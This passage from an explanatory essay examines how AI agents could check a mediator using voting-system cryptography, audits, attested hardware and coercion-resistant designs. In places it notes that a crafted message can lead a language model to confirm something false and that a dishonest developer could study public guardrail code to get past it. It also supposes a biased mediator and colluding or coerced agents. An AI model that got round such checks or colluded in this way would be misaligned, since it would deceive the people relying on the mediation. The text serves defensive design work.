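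Public advice can give players higher payoffs than private advice. The contract could announce (C, C) every time, which gives each driver 6 instead of 5 and requires no random draw. Hubáček and Yeo's formula then sets the deposit at 2 points, although the deposit in their worked example is 10. Their method works only for two players, and it is open to extortion when the payoffs are unequal.

Row and Column's game shows another weakness of public advice. Suppose the contract announces (C, G), which gives each player 4. No other single pair of moves would help one player without hurting the other, so the contract may recommend (C, G). But the players could agree to choose between (A, E) and (B, F) by a public coin toss, which would give each an average of 50, and then report that both had obeyed. Hubáček and Yeo's stronger guarantee against such agreements requires that no other lottery be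 better for the players. This requirement rules out the draw that society wanted.

Neither contract collects private reports. The envelope device can, as long as everyone comes to the same table.

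## How would an AI mediator be checked in the same way?

The envelope method needs everyone at one table, but AI agents would normally communicate with a mediator over a network. Voting systems already provide most of the tools for checking a mediator remotely.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have a broken boiler, and a repair company has one visit left today. Each household has an AI agent that privately reports to an AI mediator how urgent the repair is, from 0 to 10. Under the mediator's announced rule, the household with the highest number gets the visit, a random draw settles ties, and each agent receives only the message "visit" or "wait". Alice's agent reports 8, Bob's 9 and Carol's 3, so the engineer goes to Bob.

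*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) sets out the standard model of mediation, in which the rule assigns probabilities to recommendations for every combination of reports. Probabilities are awkward to check, but in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2026), Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski treat the random bits as another input to the rule, which avoids this problem. Once the bits are fixed, the rule has a single right answer for each combination of reports, just as a vote count has for a given set of ballots.

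### Seven stages

Some stages of the following design come from published protocols. Others are only inferences from voting.

1. Commit to the rule. The mediator publishes its rule, or a commitment to it, before it receives any reports. Canetti and colleagues start their protocol this way, much as Prêt à Voter commits to the order of its candidates. Participants still have to trust the software that checks the commitment.
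2. Post encrypted reports. Each agent encrypts its report for the mediator, signs it and posts it on a bulletin board. The blockchain voting system MACI already works like this. Voting experience suggests two additions. Each agent should prove that its report is between 0 and 10, and the board should reject copies. Otherwise Carol's agent could copy Bob's encrypted 9 without reading it and have an even chance of the visit.
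3. Confirm inclusion. Each agent looks for its own entry, as a Helios voter does. Everyone has to trust that the board shows them all the same list. MACI ties each message to the one before it with a hash, so the coordinator's proof fails if it skips a message.
4. Compute. The mediator decrypts the reports and applies the rule. Participants have to trust it with their secrets here, unless several servers share the work as election trustees share a key. For a tie, Canetti and colleagues' method has the mediator commit to a random bit before each agent adds one of its own. If the mediator's bit is 1 and the agents choose 0, 1 and 1, the sum is odd and the second of the tied agents wins. One honest participant is enough to make the draw fair, provided that the agents choose simultaneously. (If the agents' bits are public, they also provide the shared randomness that let Row and Column escape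 their rule.)
5. Deliver sealed recommendations. The mediator encrypts each answer with the recipient's public key and posts it. The agent decrypts the posted copy, so the mediator can't post one answer and privately send another. Canetti and colleagues suggest showing and proving to each participant only their own part of the outcome, but using the board for this is an inference from voting.
6. Publish a proof. The mediator proves in zero knowledge that the sealed answers follow from the rule, the sealed reports and the random bits. MACI's coordinator proves a public result from encrypted inputs, and Canetti and colleagues prove an outcome from a hidden rule. Joining the two is possible in theory, but participants must trust the cryptography and the program that implements it.
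7. Hear complaints. The mediator signs an acknowledgement of every report. An agent whose report is missing from the board can then prove it, as a voter can with a signed receipt. This stage is another inference from voting, and it needs somebody whom both sides accept as a judge.

After the fifth stage, each agent has a receipt, because the agent can decrypt its answer in front of somebody else. *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second Device* (2023) describes a possible alternative. A voter receives a proof that her encrypted ballot contains her choice, but she can't use it to convince a vote buyer. A mediator could prove the contents of a sealed answer to an agent in a similar way, if the agent didn't hold the decryption key.

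The range proof in the second stage should take very little computing time. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which one agent proves to another that a secret number is within a limit. For a 32-bit number, an ordinary processor made the proof in 6.2 milliseconds and checked it in 1 millisecond.

### Proving that somebody else was more urgent

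Alice's agent needs to check that "wait" was the right answer, but the mediator must not reveal the other two reports. Canetti and colleagues solve a similar problem for a seller with a hidden price. The seller commits to the price one binary digit at a time, using two public numbers, g and h. The seller publishes g^r for a 0 and h^r for a 1, where r is a fresh random number.

With g = 2 and h = 3, modulo 23, a 1 with r = 4 becomes 3^4 = 12. A 0 with r = 10 becomes 2^10, which is also 12, so nobody can tell from the published number whether the digit is 0 or 1. With realistically large numbers, someone who had committed to a 1 could not find the matching power of g, so they could not later pass the digit off as a 0. This works only if nobody knows which power of g equals h. The Swiss shuffle proof failed because its servers knew a secret of this kind.

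In the boiler example, the agents would make these commitments themselves and send the mediator their random numbers in encrypted form. In binary, 8 is 1000, and a four-digit binary number is at least 8 exactly when its first digit is 1. Bob's 9 is 1001 and Carol's 3 is 0011, so the mediator only has to prove that Bob's or Carol's report starts with a 1. It can do this without revealing whose report it is by using the same either/or proof that voters use for their ballots.

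A similar proof can compare two hidden numbers. The first is no larger than the second if, at every position, at least one of these is true:

- the first number has a 0;
- the second number has a 1;
- at some earlier position, the first has a 0 and the second has a 1.

For 1000 and 1001 (8 and 9 in binary), every position passes. If the numbers are swapped, the last position fails all three tests, so the mediator could not prove that 9 is at most 8. Canetti and colleagues extend the method to any calculation by committing to every intermediate bit and proving each step.

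### What each participant can check

With all seven stages in place, the participants and the public could check different things.

| | Can check | Still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent | Its 8 is on the board, its answer is "wait", and another agent reported at least 8 | Which agent that was, or its exact report |
| Bob's agent | Its 9 is on the board, its answer is "visit", and nobody reported more than 9 | The other two reports |
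| Carol's agent | Its 3 is on the board, its answer is "wait", and another agent reported at least 3 | Which agent that was, or its exact report |
| An outsider | Three valid reports went in, and the sealed answers follow the rule | Any report, or who got the visit |

Alice's agent has learned something about its rivals from "wait" itself, though the proof added nothing further. If the agent had considered every report from 0 to 10 equally likely, it would have put the chance that at least one rival had reported 8 or more at 1 − (8/11)², or about 47%, and now it is certain that one did. An agent that reports 0 and gets the visit learns that both of the others also reported 0, just as a unanimous election reveals everyone's vote.

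Publishing less would not help. Rojjha and colleagues prove that their voting protocol can hide the full tally from the public and reveal only the chosen result, such as the winner, but the mediator already reveals no more than that. If the same three households competed every day and the other two never changed their reports, Alice's agent could still find the highest rival report in about four days by varying its own.

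### Reading the reports without controlling the result

In the fourth stage, the mediator sees every report. Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) shows that participants can trust somebody to keep their secrets without also trusting them to get the result right. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed MACI in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*.

Voters sign their votes, encrypt them for a coordinator and post them on Ethereum. They can also post an encrypted message that replaces their signing key, after which votes signed with the old key no longer count. When voting ends, the coordinator decrypts the messages, processes them in order and publishes the result. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) describes two accompanying proofs, one that the coordinator used only valid messages and another that these messages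 produce the announced result.

Voters can change their keys, which makes it hard to sell a vote. Alice can prove to a buyer that a particular message contains a vote for Bob, but she can't prove that she hadn't already replaced the key that signed it. The coordinator knows whether she had, and could tell the buyer. According to MACI's documentation, the system therefore resists collusion only if the coordinator is honest, but even a dishonest coordinator cannot censor votes or falsify the tally. The encrypted votes have to be public because the coordinator must prove that it left none out.

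Buterin's proposal covers any function of the participants' actions, so it could be used to find the most urgent repair as well as to count votes. It would still need the fifth stage, because it publishes one result for everybody.

MACI's proofs protect the count, so *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* goes too far in objecting that MACI rests all its security on a central authority. But the coordinator does have a good deal of power. MACI's team lead, ctrlc03, acknowledged in *2025 High Level Roadmap and recap* (2025) that the coordinator could collude with bribers or refuse to finish a poll. The team planned to divide the role, either by having several parties compute jointly or by calculating on encrypted votes. A mediator could likewise refuse to answer, and a proof of correctness would not prevent that.

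The proofs also depend on the program that defines what they prove. In an audit, PSE (2024) found an error in this program that let the coordinator censor votes. In a simplified example, a voter has placed 5 votes on option 2, has 1 left and wants to raise the total to 6. Her request is valid, but the program let the coordinator look up her votes for option 0 instead. If she had none there, the program calculated her limit as 1 instead of 6, and the coordinator could reject the request with a proof that passed. In a later audit, Liao and Kumar (2026) found that people could register and vote several times with a single identity.

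### Keeping the rule secret

A mediator may also want to hide its rule, for instance because the rule reveals the repair company's costs. The traditional solution is to confide the secret to someone else. Canetti and colleagues retell how Goethe left a secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer to find out what the poem was worth to his publisher. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

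Their protocol needs no lawyer. Whoever runs the rule publishes a commitment to it, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule has certain properties. The participants then submit their reports, and the outcome comes with a proof that it follows from the hidden rule. The participants never see the rule, even afterwards.

One useful property to prove is that no one can gain by lying. In one of their examples, a seller offers a half chance of winning an item for a hidden price s₁, and the other half chance for a further s₂. A buyer gets the first half chance if half of their stated value is at least s₁, and the second if it is also at least s₂. Suppose s₁ is 6 and s₂ is 2. A buyer who values the item at 10 and reports this honestly gets nothing, because 5 is less than 6. By claiming a value of 12, the same buyer gets the item for 8 and gains 2. A buyer can never gain by lying if s₁ is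 no larger than s₂, and the seller can use the digit-by-digit comparison to prove that this condition holds without revealing either price.

An earlier version of the paper applied the method to correlated equilibria. In the game of Chicken, each driver would see proof that obeying the mediator is worthwhile and that the draw is fair, without learning the odds.

In the published protocol, however, the participants' reports are public. The earlier version also described a way to hide both the reports and the rule, but hiding reports without a mediator gives participants more possible moves, and so more ways to make threats. A mediator that is allowed to read the reports avoids some of this difficulty, but participants must trust it as MACI's voters trust their coordinator.

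### When the rule is a judgement

So far the rule, like a vote count, has been a short public function that anyone can write a program to repeat. But households may prefer to explain their situation in words. If Alice's agent writes that the boiler is leaking and her father is 84, and Bob's agent writes that he has a newborn and no hot water, a language model would have to decide which case is more urgent. Its answer comes from a calculation with billions of numbers, and there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. Even a perfect proof could show only that a given model produced that answer from a given prompt.

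*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) proposes using models as trusted third parties. The participants agree in advance on the model, the prompt, and limits on inputs and outputs. For example, two research groups could submit their project lists and learn only whether they are competing. The model must not retain the data, and the system running it must control where information flows and let users verify the set-up.

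The proposal handles messy problems that cryptography can't, but Shumailov and colleagues accept that its guarantees are heuristic, while those of cryptography rest on mathematical proofs. They think this is partly unavoidable because ordinary language is often too imprecise to define a correct answer.

They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the precise task of checking whether any two connected points in a graph coloured with three colours had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time and accepted 14% of the correct colourings. AI has improved so much since then that these scores are weak evidence about current models. The model was better at writing code to check a colouring than at checking one itself, which is a more lasting finding.

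This suggests dividing the mediator's work between a language model and ordinary code. The model could turn each household's message into a number from 0 to 10, and the code could compare the numbers and prove the result. Only the three scores would then depend on the model's judgement. Gopalakrishna is stricter and keeps language models out of verification altogether, because a malicious message can cause a model to confirm something false.

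Outsiders can check a model most thoroughly if they have a copy of it, but Alice's agent could then practise on its own copy until it found a wording that scored 10. Voters can't gain an advantage this way, because a ballot counts only once however it is worded.

### Sending decoys

Where proofs are impractical, the challenge audit could be used to check a mediator, though this use is inferred from voting. An auditor sends the mediator invented requests, waits until it has committed to its answers, and then reveals which requests were invented. Anyone can rerun the rule on those requests and compare the results with the mediator's answers. If 3% of requests are invented and the mediator gives 100 biased answers, then by the detection formula for ballots, its chance of escaping detection is 0.97^100, or about 5%.

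Alice can open a test ballot without exposing anyone else's vote, but nobody can check the answer about the boilers without all three reports, so the auditor has to play the part of all three households.

The decoys must also look real. A mediator that favours Bob needs to cheat only when Bob's agent takes part. If no decoy uses his identity, the auditor will miss the bias, however many decoys it sends. The auditor would need either Bob's cooperation, which he has little reason to give, or a system in which the mediator sees only pseudonyms.

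The rule must also be repeatable. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the mediator has to commit to its random numbers along with the model, prompt and settings. Otherwise the auditor can only look for patterns. Suppose the mediator gives Bob 60% of ties when he should get half. He would win about 60 of 100 decoy ties, but a fair draw would give him at least that many about 3% of the time. If 3% of ties are decoys, the auditor would need more than 3,000 ties to collect even this much evidence.

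*OVIG* (2026) describes a related audit of AI training. The company that trains a model commits to records of the process, and a committee replays randomly chosen parts of it. The method assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it doesn't keep data private during disputes. Decoys avoid the privacy problem because their reports are invented.

### Checking what ran

Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can each show that a particular model produced an answer. With attestation, the model runs in a protected part of a computer, called a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement of exactly what ran. *Conditional Recall* (2025) reports a performance loss of no more than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, but warns that such hardware is not immune to attack. Shumailov and colleagues note that secrets can also leak through the time a calculation takes or the power it uses.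 A zero-knowledge proof of the model's whole calculation would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it takes far more computing, and Gopalakrishna leaves such proofs out of the gateway. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also uses secure hardware, because running generative models on private data with cryptography takes a lot of computing.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation more narrowly, to let a developer who keeps an AI agent secret prove that its answers passed through a public safety filter, or guardrail. The hardware hashes the program containing the guardrail, then loads the secret agent into that program. With each answer, it signs this hash together with a hash of the user's request and the answer. The user can check the first hash against the public program and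 the second against the conversation.

The check caught every simulated attempt to change the guardrail, the signed statement or the answer. It made responses 25% to 38% slower, and the computer cost about 18 times as much per hour as a typical one without the secure hardware. Users also had to trust Amazon, which supplied that hardware. The agent and the content filter called language models through outside services, so the hardware could show which services the program contacted but not what happened inside them.

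Jin and colleagues warn against treating such a proof as proof of safety. One of their guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer could study the public code to find ways past it. A mediator's guardrail would have similar limits. If it checked only that exactly one household got the visit, a mediator that always chose Bob would pass.

### True reports and fair rules

Nothing in the seven stages stops Carol's agent from reporting 10. If all three agents report 10, the visit goes to a random household and every proof passes. The mediator couldn't prove that honest reporting is an agent's best strategy under this rule, because an agent can do better by exaggerating. Charging the winner could discourage exaggeration, but it would also favour richer households.

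Gopalakrishna points out that a proof about a secret number applies to the number an agent committed to, which may not match the original record. Gopalakrishna suggests having secure hardware read the record and tying its signed statement to the proof, but tests so far have used only a mock signing authority. A boiler's sensors could report a fault this way, but not how badly a household needs heating.

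Even honest participants can disagree about the facts a rule depends on. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) considers a seller's agent that promises to leave the buyer a share of an item's value, and a buyer's agent that insists on keeping a share. Suppose both shares are 20%, but the seller's agent values the item at 100 and the buyer's at 90. The seller's agent asks for 80 and the buyer's agent will pay at most 72, and proving that each followed its rule would not close that gap.

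A proof that the mediator followed its rule doesn't make the rule fair. If the repair company's rule adds 2 points to every report from Bob, the mediator can commit to that rule, follow it exactly and prove that it did. Alice can read the rule and go elsewhere if it is public, but if it is hidden, she can judge it only by the properties that the mediator chose to prove.

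## What changes when the participants are AI agents?

Election designers have to allow for voters who rarely check their ballots and make mistakes when they do. An AI agent can run every check on a mediator in a fraction of a second. But it lacks the privacy a voter has in a voting booth, because whoever runs its software can usually read its messages, keys and logs.

### Agents that check everything

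*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes signed records of what AI agents do and measures how long they take to check. On a laptop, checking one record took about 0.28 milliseconds and checking 100,000 took about 32 seconds, not counting download time.

Frequent checks matter more for a mediator than for an election, because a mediator has fewer participants. Someone rigging Takoma Park's mayoral race would have had to switch 169 votes, while a dishonest mediator may need to drop only a few reports. If 3.8% of participants checked, as in Takoma Park, a mediator that dropped three reports would have an 89% chance of escaping detection (0.962^3). If 95% of agents checked, the chance would be 1 in 8,000 (0.05^3).

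This calculation treats the checks as independent, but agents that run the same program will all miss the same error. Helios's official checker calculated the same incomplete hash as Helios itself, so even a million copies of it would have missed the error. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) raises a similar concern about voters who delegate their votes to the same language model, because one failure or bias would affect them all. One good checker can expose a false public proof, but the agent that sent a report may be the only one able to notice that it is missing from the bulletin board.

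People still have to choose the checking program carefully. If Alice gets her agent from the company that runs the mediator, she has no independent check, and she may never find out whether the agent ran any check.

People also have to decide what to do about an alarm. An agent won't misread an 8 as a 0, as a voter in Takoma Park did, but a faulty update could make thousands of correct results look wrong at once. Agents can also file false complaints as easily as true ones. A mediator's signed acknowledgements would help a judge work out which complaints are valid, but the engineer may already be at Bob's house by then. Somebody has to decide in advance whether an unresolved complaint stops the visit.

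An agent's owner can misunderstand what a check has proved. Figuera gives the example of a public log that contains twenty records of an agent's actions but returns only ten. All ten are valid, so the owner can easily conclude that the agent did nothing else. To rule out missing records, she would have to download the whole log, compare several independent logs, or get a signed statement that the list is complete. Figuera's first version doesn't provide such a statement.

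### No private booth

*VoteXX* (2023), a paper on resisting coercion, says the voting booth has helped protect voters from bribes and threats for over 150 years. It argues that the booth is becoming untenable as people vote from home, where a relative can watch them or a phone can stream the vote to a buyer.

The risks depend on who runs the agent. If Alice runs it on her own computer, its obedience to her isn't coercion, because the agent is her tool. But if a hosting company (the operator) runs it, the operator may have its own interests and could read her report, change it, or sell it to Bob.

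Defences against coercion let voters secretly disobey the coercer. An agent can't secretly disobey an operator with full access, because the operator can see every instruction the agent carries out. Qiao and colleagues found that voters need a secret agreed with the authorities beforehand to resist last-minute coercion. Such a secret wouldn't help an agent, because the operator could read it.

Sealed hardware, such as a trusted execution environment, could provide something like a voting booth, because a hosting company could run Alice's agent in it without reading her report. But the hardware also produces a signed statement of what ran, which a briber could use to check that Alice ran the agent he paid her to run.

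### Promises that hardware can enforce

*Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, explains how sealed hardware can stop a voter from taking a bribe and then voting as she likes. Cryptographers usually say that Alice knows a key if she can use it to answer a challenge. But the key may exist only inside a device that restricts its use, for example by signing a ballot only if it is for Bob. Alice can still pass the usual test, and the device can prove the restriction to a vote buyer. She can keep using the key for everything else, such as managing her savings.

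This undermines coercion-resistant systems too. The hardware can prove to a buyer which of Alice's credentials is real, so she can't fool him with a fake one. But Alice can switch the device off, so the buyer is guaranteed only that she will vote for Bob or not at all.

*DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) studies bribery in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make decisions by voting on a blockchain, usually with one vote per token. DAO treasuries held more than $17 billion in total at the time. A "dark DAO" is a secret vote-buying cartel that pays its members only if they vote as directed. Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype with sealed hardware, but considered such cartels a future threat rather than a current one. In most DAOs, a few large holders decide the result. As control spreads to more people, a briber has to pay more of them,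 and an automated scheme becomes more useful.

When a mediator has only three participants, one corrupt agent may be enough to make it go wrong. The danger is probably larger in markets where the same few operators run thousands of agents, because a briber could buy many reports with one agreement.

Kelkar and colleagues propose that voters prove "complete knowledge" of their keys, meaning that they can obtain the key itself and use it however they like. In one version, a sealed program proves that it will show the key to its user on request. In another, the user has to solve a computing puzzle within a time limit, using a chip designed to mine cryptocurrency. These chips accept only unencrypted data, so the user can read the key as it enters the chip.

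*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) has since proposed a puzzle whose steps must be done one after another. It needs far fewer steps, so honest users might not need mining chips.

Complete knowledge restores defences that let voters change their vote, because Alice can always use her key to replace the vote she sold. Kelkar and colleagues say it would also help MACI, whose voters can secretly replace their keys. It doesn't fully restore defences that use fake credentials, since the hardware can still reveal to the buyer which credential is real.

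For a hosted agent, it also matters who has the key. If the operator created the key, a proof of complete knowledge shows only that the operator is free to misuse it. It might be better for Alice to create the key, prove that she has complete knowledge of it, and then load a copy into the agent's sealed hardware. A briber who corrupted the operator would then know that Alice could still overrule the agent.

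### When a receipt harms mediation

Suppose that Bob's boiler problem rates only a 7, so Alice's 8 would win the repair visit. Bob's landlord, who takes no part in the mediation, offers the operator of Alice's agent $50 to have it report 0. In the seven-stage design, the agent chooses the random numbers that seal its report, so it can prove that it obeyed by revealing them. Without that proof, the landlord could still offer to pay if Bob gets the visit, and secrecy would not prevent this. But whether Bob gets the visit would depend on Carol's report as well as Alice's.

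A receipt can also help participants keep a side deal. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to take turns reporting 10 and 0, so that Carol, with a genuine 9, never gets a visit. On one of Alice's turns, her agent hears "wait". Perhaps Carol reported 10 and won the tie, or perhaps Bob broke the agreement. If Bob's agent can prove that it reported 0, the deal survives. Without any proof, Alice has reason to suspect Bob, and Carol benefits from their distrust.

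Some side deals need no receipt because they enforce themselves. If Row and Column agree to let a public coin toss choose between (A, E) and (B, F), either player who breaks the agreement suffers a disastrous loss. Receipt-freeness does not prevent such deals.

In Chicken, a driver can be worse off merely for being able to prove what the mediator said, because the other driver may take silence for a C and drive on, as could happen with private advice on a blockchain. If only the first driver has this ability, the three equally likely draws turn out like this:

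| Advice | What the first driver shows | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (D, C) | Proof of D | (D, C) | 7, 2 |
| (C, D) | Nothing | (C, D) | 2, 7 |
| (C, C) | Nothing | (C, D) | 2, 7 |

The first driver averages (7 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 3.67, instead of the 5 that private advice would give. Refusing to show a D doesn't help, because the second driver would assume it was a C and both would crash. A driver in this position should prefer a mediator whose advice nobody can prove.

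### The receipts an owner needs

Alice also has a good reason to want evidence. If a hosting company runs her agent, its logs tell her only what the company chooses to record. Figuera's system, called Sello, has the services that the agent contacts keep the records instead:

1. The agent carries a signed token that contains Alice's public encryption key.
2. When the agent contacts a service, the service checks the token and writes a record of the action, its time and its result. The record includes hashes of what went in and what came out.
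3. The service encrypts the record so that only Alice can read it, signs it and posts it to a public log.
4. Alice uses the token to find her records, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

The operator can't forge these records without a service's signing key, even if it completely controls the agent. But an agent that contacts no services leaves no records, and a service that conspires with the operator can sign a false one. To partly address such conspiracies, Figuera proposes comparing records from several services involved in the same action. This works poorly for mediation, because the mediator may be the only service involved. Another problem is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Figuera says services currently have no reason to take part, though legal requirements to keep logs, such as those in the EU's AI Act, might give them one.

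Sello protects confidentiality, but it is the opposite of receipt-free. If the mediator's record shows that Alice's agent reported 0, she can let the landlord decrypt the record, and the mediator's signature will convince him. Even without decrypting anything, someone who has the agent's token can see whether the agent used the mediator, which would help a coercer who had ordered it not to. Figuera suggests encrypting records for a regulator as well as the owner, which would help with audits but give another party access to the evidence.

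A designated-verifier proof might serve both purposes. The mediator would prove the statement "this record is accurate, or I know Alice's private key" instead of signing the record. The proof would convince Alice but not the landlord, since Alice could have forged it with her key. This would work only if the operator didn't have her key, since with the key it could forge records to deceive her.

The drawback is that Alice can't convince a judge either. The mediator's signed acknowledgement could still prove that her encrypted report arrived, and the public proof would expose any errors in the calculation. She couldn't prove a complaint about the private record itself, but most serious complaints wouldn't depend on it.

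Sealed hardware also threatens this solution. Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019), in *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, studied messaging apps that let either party forge a conversation, so that neither can prove what the other wrote. If one party's app runs in sealed hardware, the hardware can certify that a message arrived and that nobody used the keys to forge it. They demonstrated this with Signal, and the other party could not detect it. They point out that the method also works on zero-knowledge proofs meant to convince only the person who takes part in them.

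*On Tamper-Resistance from a Theoretical Viewpoint* (Mateus and Vaudenay, 2009) had already described how sealed devices could be used to sell votes. It concluded that sealing a device is "in some sense incompatible with privacy".

Gunn and colleagues suggest a defence in which the recipient's device first proves that the message keys also exist outside the sealed area. The recipient could then have forged the conversation, so a certified copy of it proves nothing. This is an early form of complete knowledge. The defence works against an attacker who can change only the software. Gunn and colleagues prove that no defence is possible against an attacker who can also add hardware, unless the recipient gives up being sure who sent the message. An operator with its own servers is an attacker of this second kind.

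A briber may not need proof this strong. Leiken and Park argue that courts have always dealt with forgeable evidence and weigh it by its context. The landlord might similarly accept an ordinary log from an operator with a good reputation. So designated-verifier proofs could let an honest owner audit her agent without giving outsiders an easy way to demand evidence, but they can't stop a determined seller who controls the hardware.

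### Replacing a coerced report

Li and Pournaras's voting scheme gives coerced voters another way to resist. It is designed for liquid democracy, in which people either vote directly or pass their vote to a delegate, who may pass it on. Each voter encrypts their choice and posts it on a public ledger, and a committee that shares the keys reveals all the choices after voting ends. Only each voter's latest submission counts, so a coerced voter can replace a forced vote by submitting again before voting ends.

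If a coercer dictates Alice's choice, she posts it and gives him the random numbers as proof. She then posts a second submission with her real choice. He can see that she posted again, but until the reveal he can't tell whether she repeated his choice or replaced it. Li and Pournaras prove this on the assumptions that the encryption is secure and that too few committee members are corrupt to open it early. They are also frank about what the method can't do:

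| What the coercer does | Can Alice escape by posting again? |
|---|---|
| Demands proof of what one submission contains | Yes |
| Allows her only one submission | Only if everyone posts repeatedly on a fixed schedule |
| Dictates a submission just before the deadline and checks that it is the last | No |
| Forbids her to post anything | No |
| Obtains her signing key | No |
| Waits until the committee reveals the choices | No |

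Agents would handle the fixed schedule better than people. Few voters would post a new ballot every hour for a week, but an agent could easily do it. If the coercer is an outsider such as Bob's landlord, Bob's agent could post the 0 the landlord paid for, then replace it with an 8 at the next scheduled time. The reports would have to stay secret afterwards, though, or the landlord would wait until they were revealed.

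The method fails if the coercer is the agent's operator. The operator has the signing key, sees every submission before the agent encrypts it, and can post another afterward. The proof by Li and Pournaras covers only voters whom the attacker doesn't control, so it doesn't cover a hosted agent in this case.

Alice might still be able to overrule the agent. She could keep a separate credential that the operator never sees, and the mediator could count a report with that credential in place of the agent's. The operator must not be able to link the new report to her, so she would need an anonymous credential like the one in Juels and colleagues' protocol. She and the mediator would have to agree on the credential beforehand, making it the kind of shared secret that Qiao and colleagues found necessary. Alice would also have to stay attentive, which is work she used an agent to avoid.

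### Extortion with a deposit

Deposits, which Hubáček and Yeo use to make players follow public advice, give players another way to coerce each other. Alice's deposit depends on Bob's report, so he can demand money from her by threatening to report her falsely.

A threat alone gives Alice no reason to pay, because Bob could take the money and destroy her deposit anyway. But he can make the threat credible with a second smart contract, in which he locks up more money than he is demanding. The contract returns his money only if he spares her deposit after she pays or destroys it after she refuses.

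This also exposes Bob, because he can't recover his locked money until Alice responds. She can therefore make a counter-demand, backed by a contract of her own. Hubáček and Yeo show that the result depends on who has more money. If Bob has no more than Alice, she can always defeat the threat and loses nothing. If he has more, she gives in at once, but he can demand at most slightly less than half of his own funds, or the cost of taking him to court if that is lower. For example, if Bob has 10 points and Alice has 8, he can get almost 5 from her, or at most about 3 if going to court would cost her 3.

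In this model, both players start with only enough money for their deposits and can add only what they win in the game. Advice that pays both players equally therefore leaves them with equal amounts. In Chicken, (C, C) is safe because each driver receives 6, but the fair three-way draw is unsafe because (C, D) and (D, C) leave one driver 5 points richer than the other.

The analysis covers two players who meet once and assumes that courts can identify the person behind each contract. Public contracts leave good evidence, but Hubáček and Yeo note that an extortioner could disguise a contract as an ordinary financial product, and that only a court could judge the intent.

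These assumptions fit AI agents poorly. An operator may have far more money than it deposits for any one game, and it could open a new account for each. Agents may also play thousands of games for small sums. If a game is worth $3 and a lawyer costs $300, the legal limit on extortion offers no protection. An operator might not need a public contract, since sealed hardware could prove privately to the victim that the agent's program will carry out the threat.
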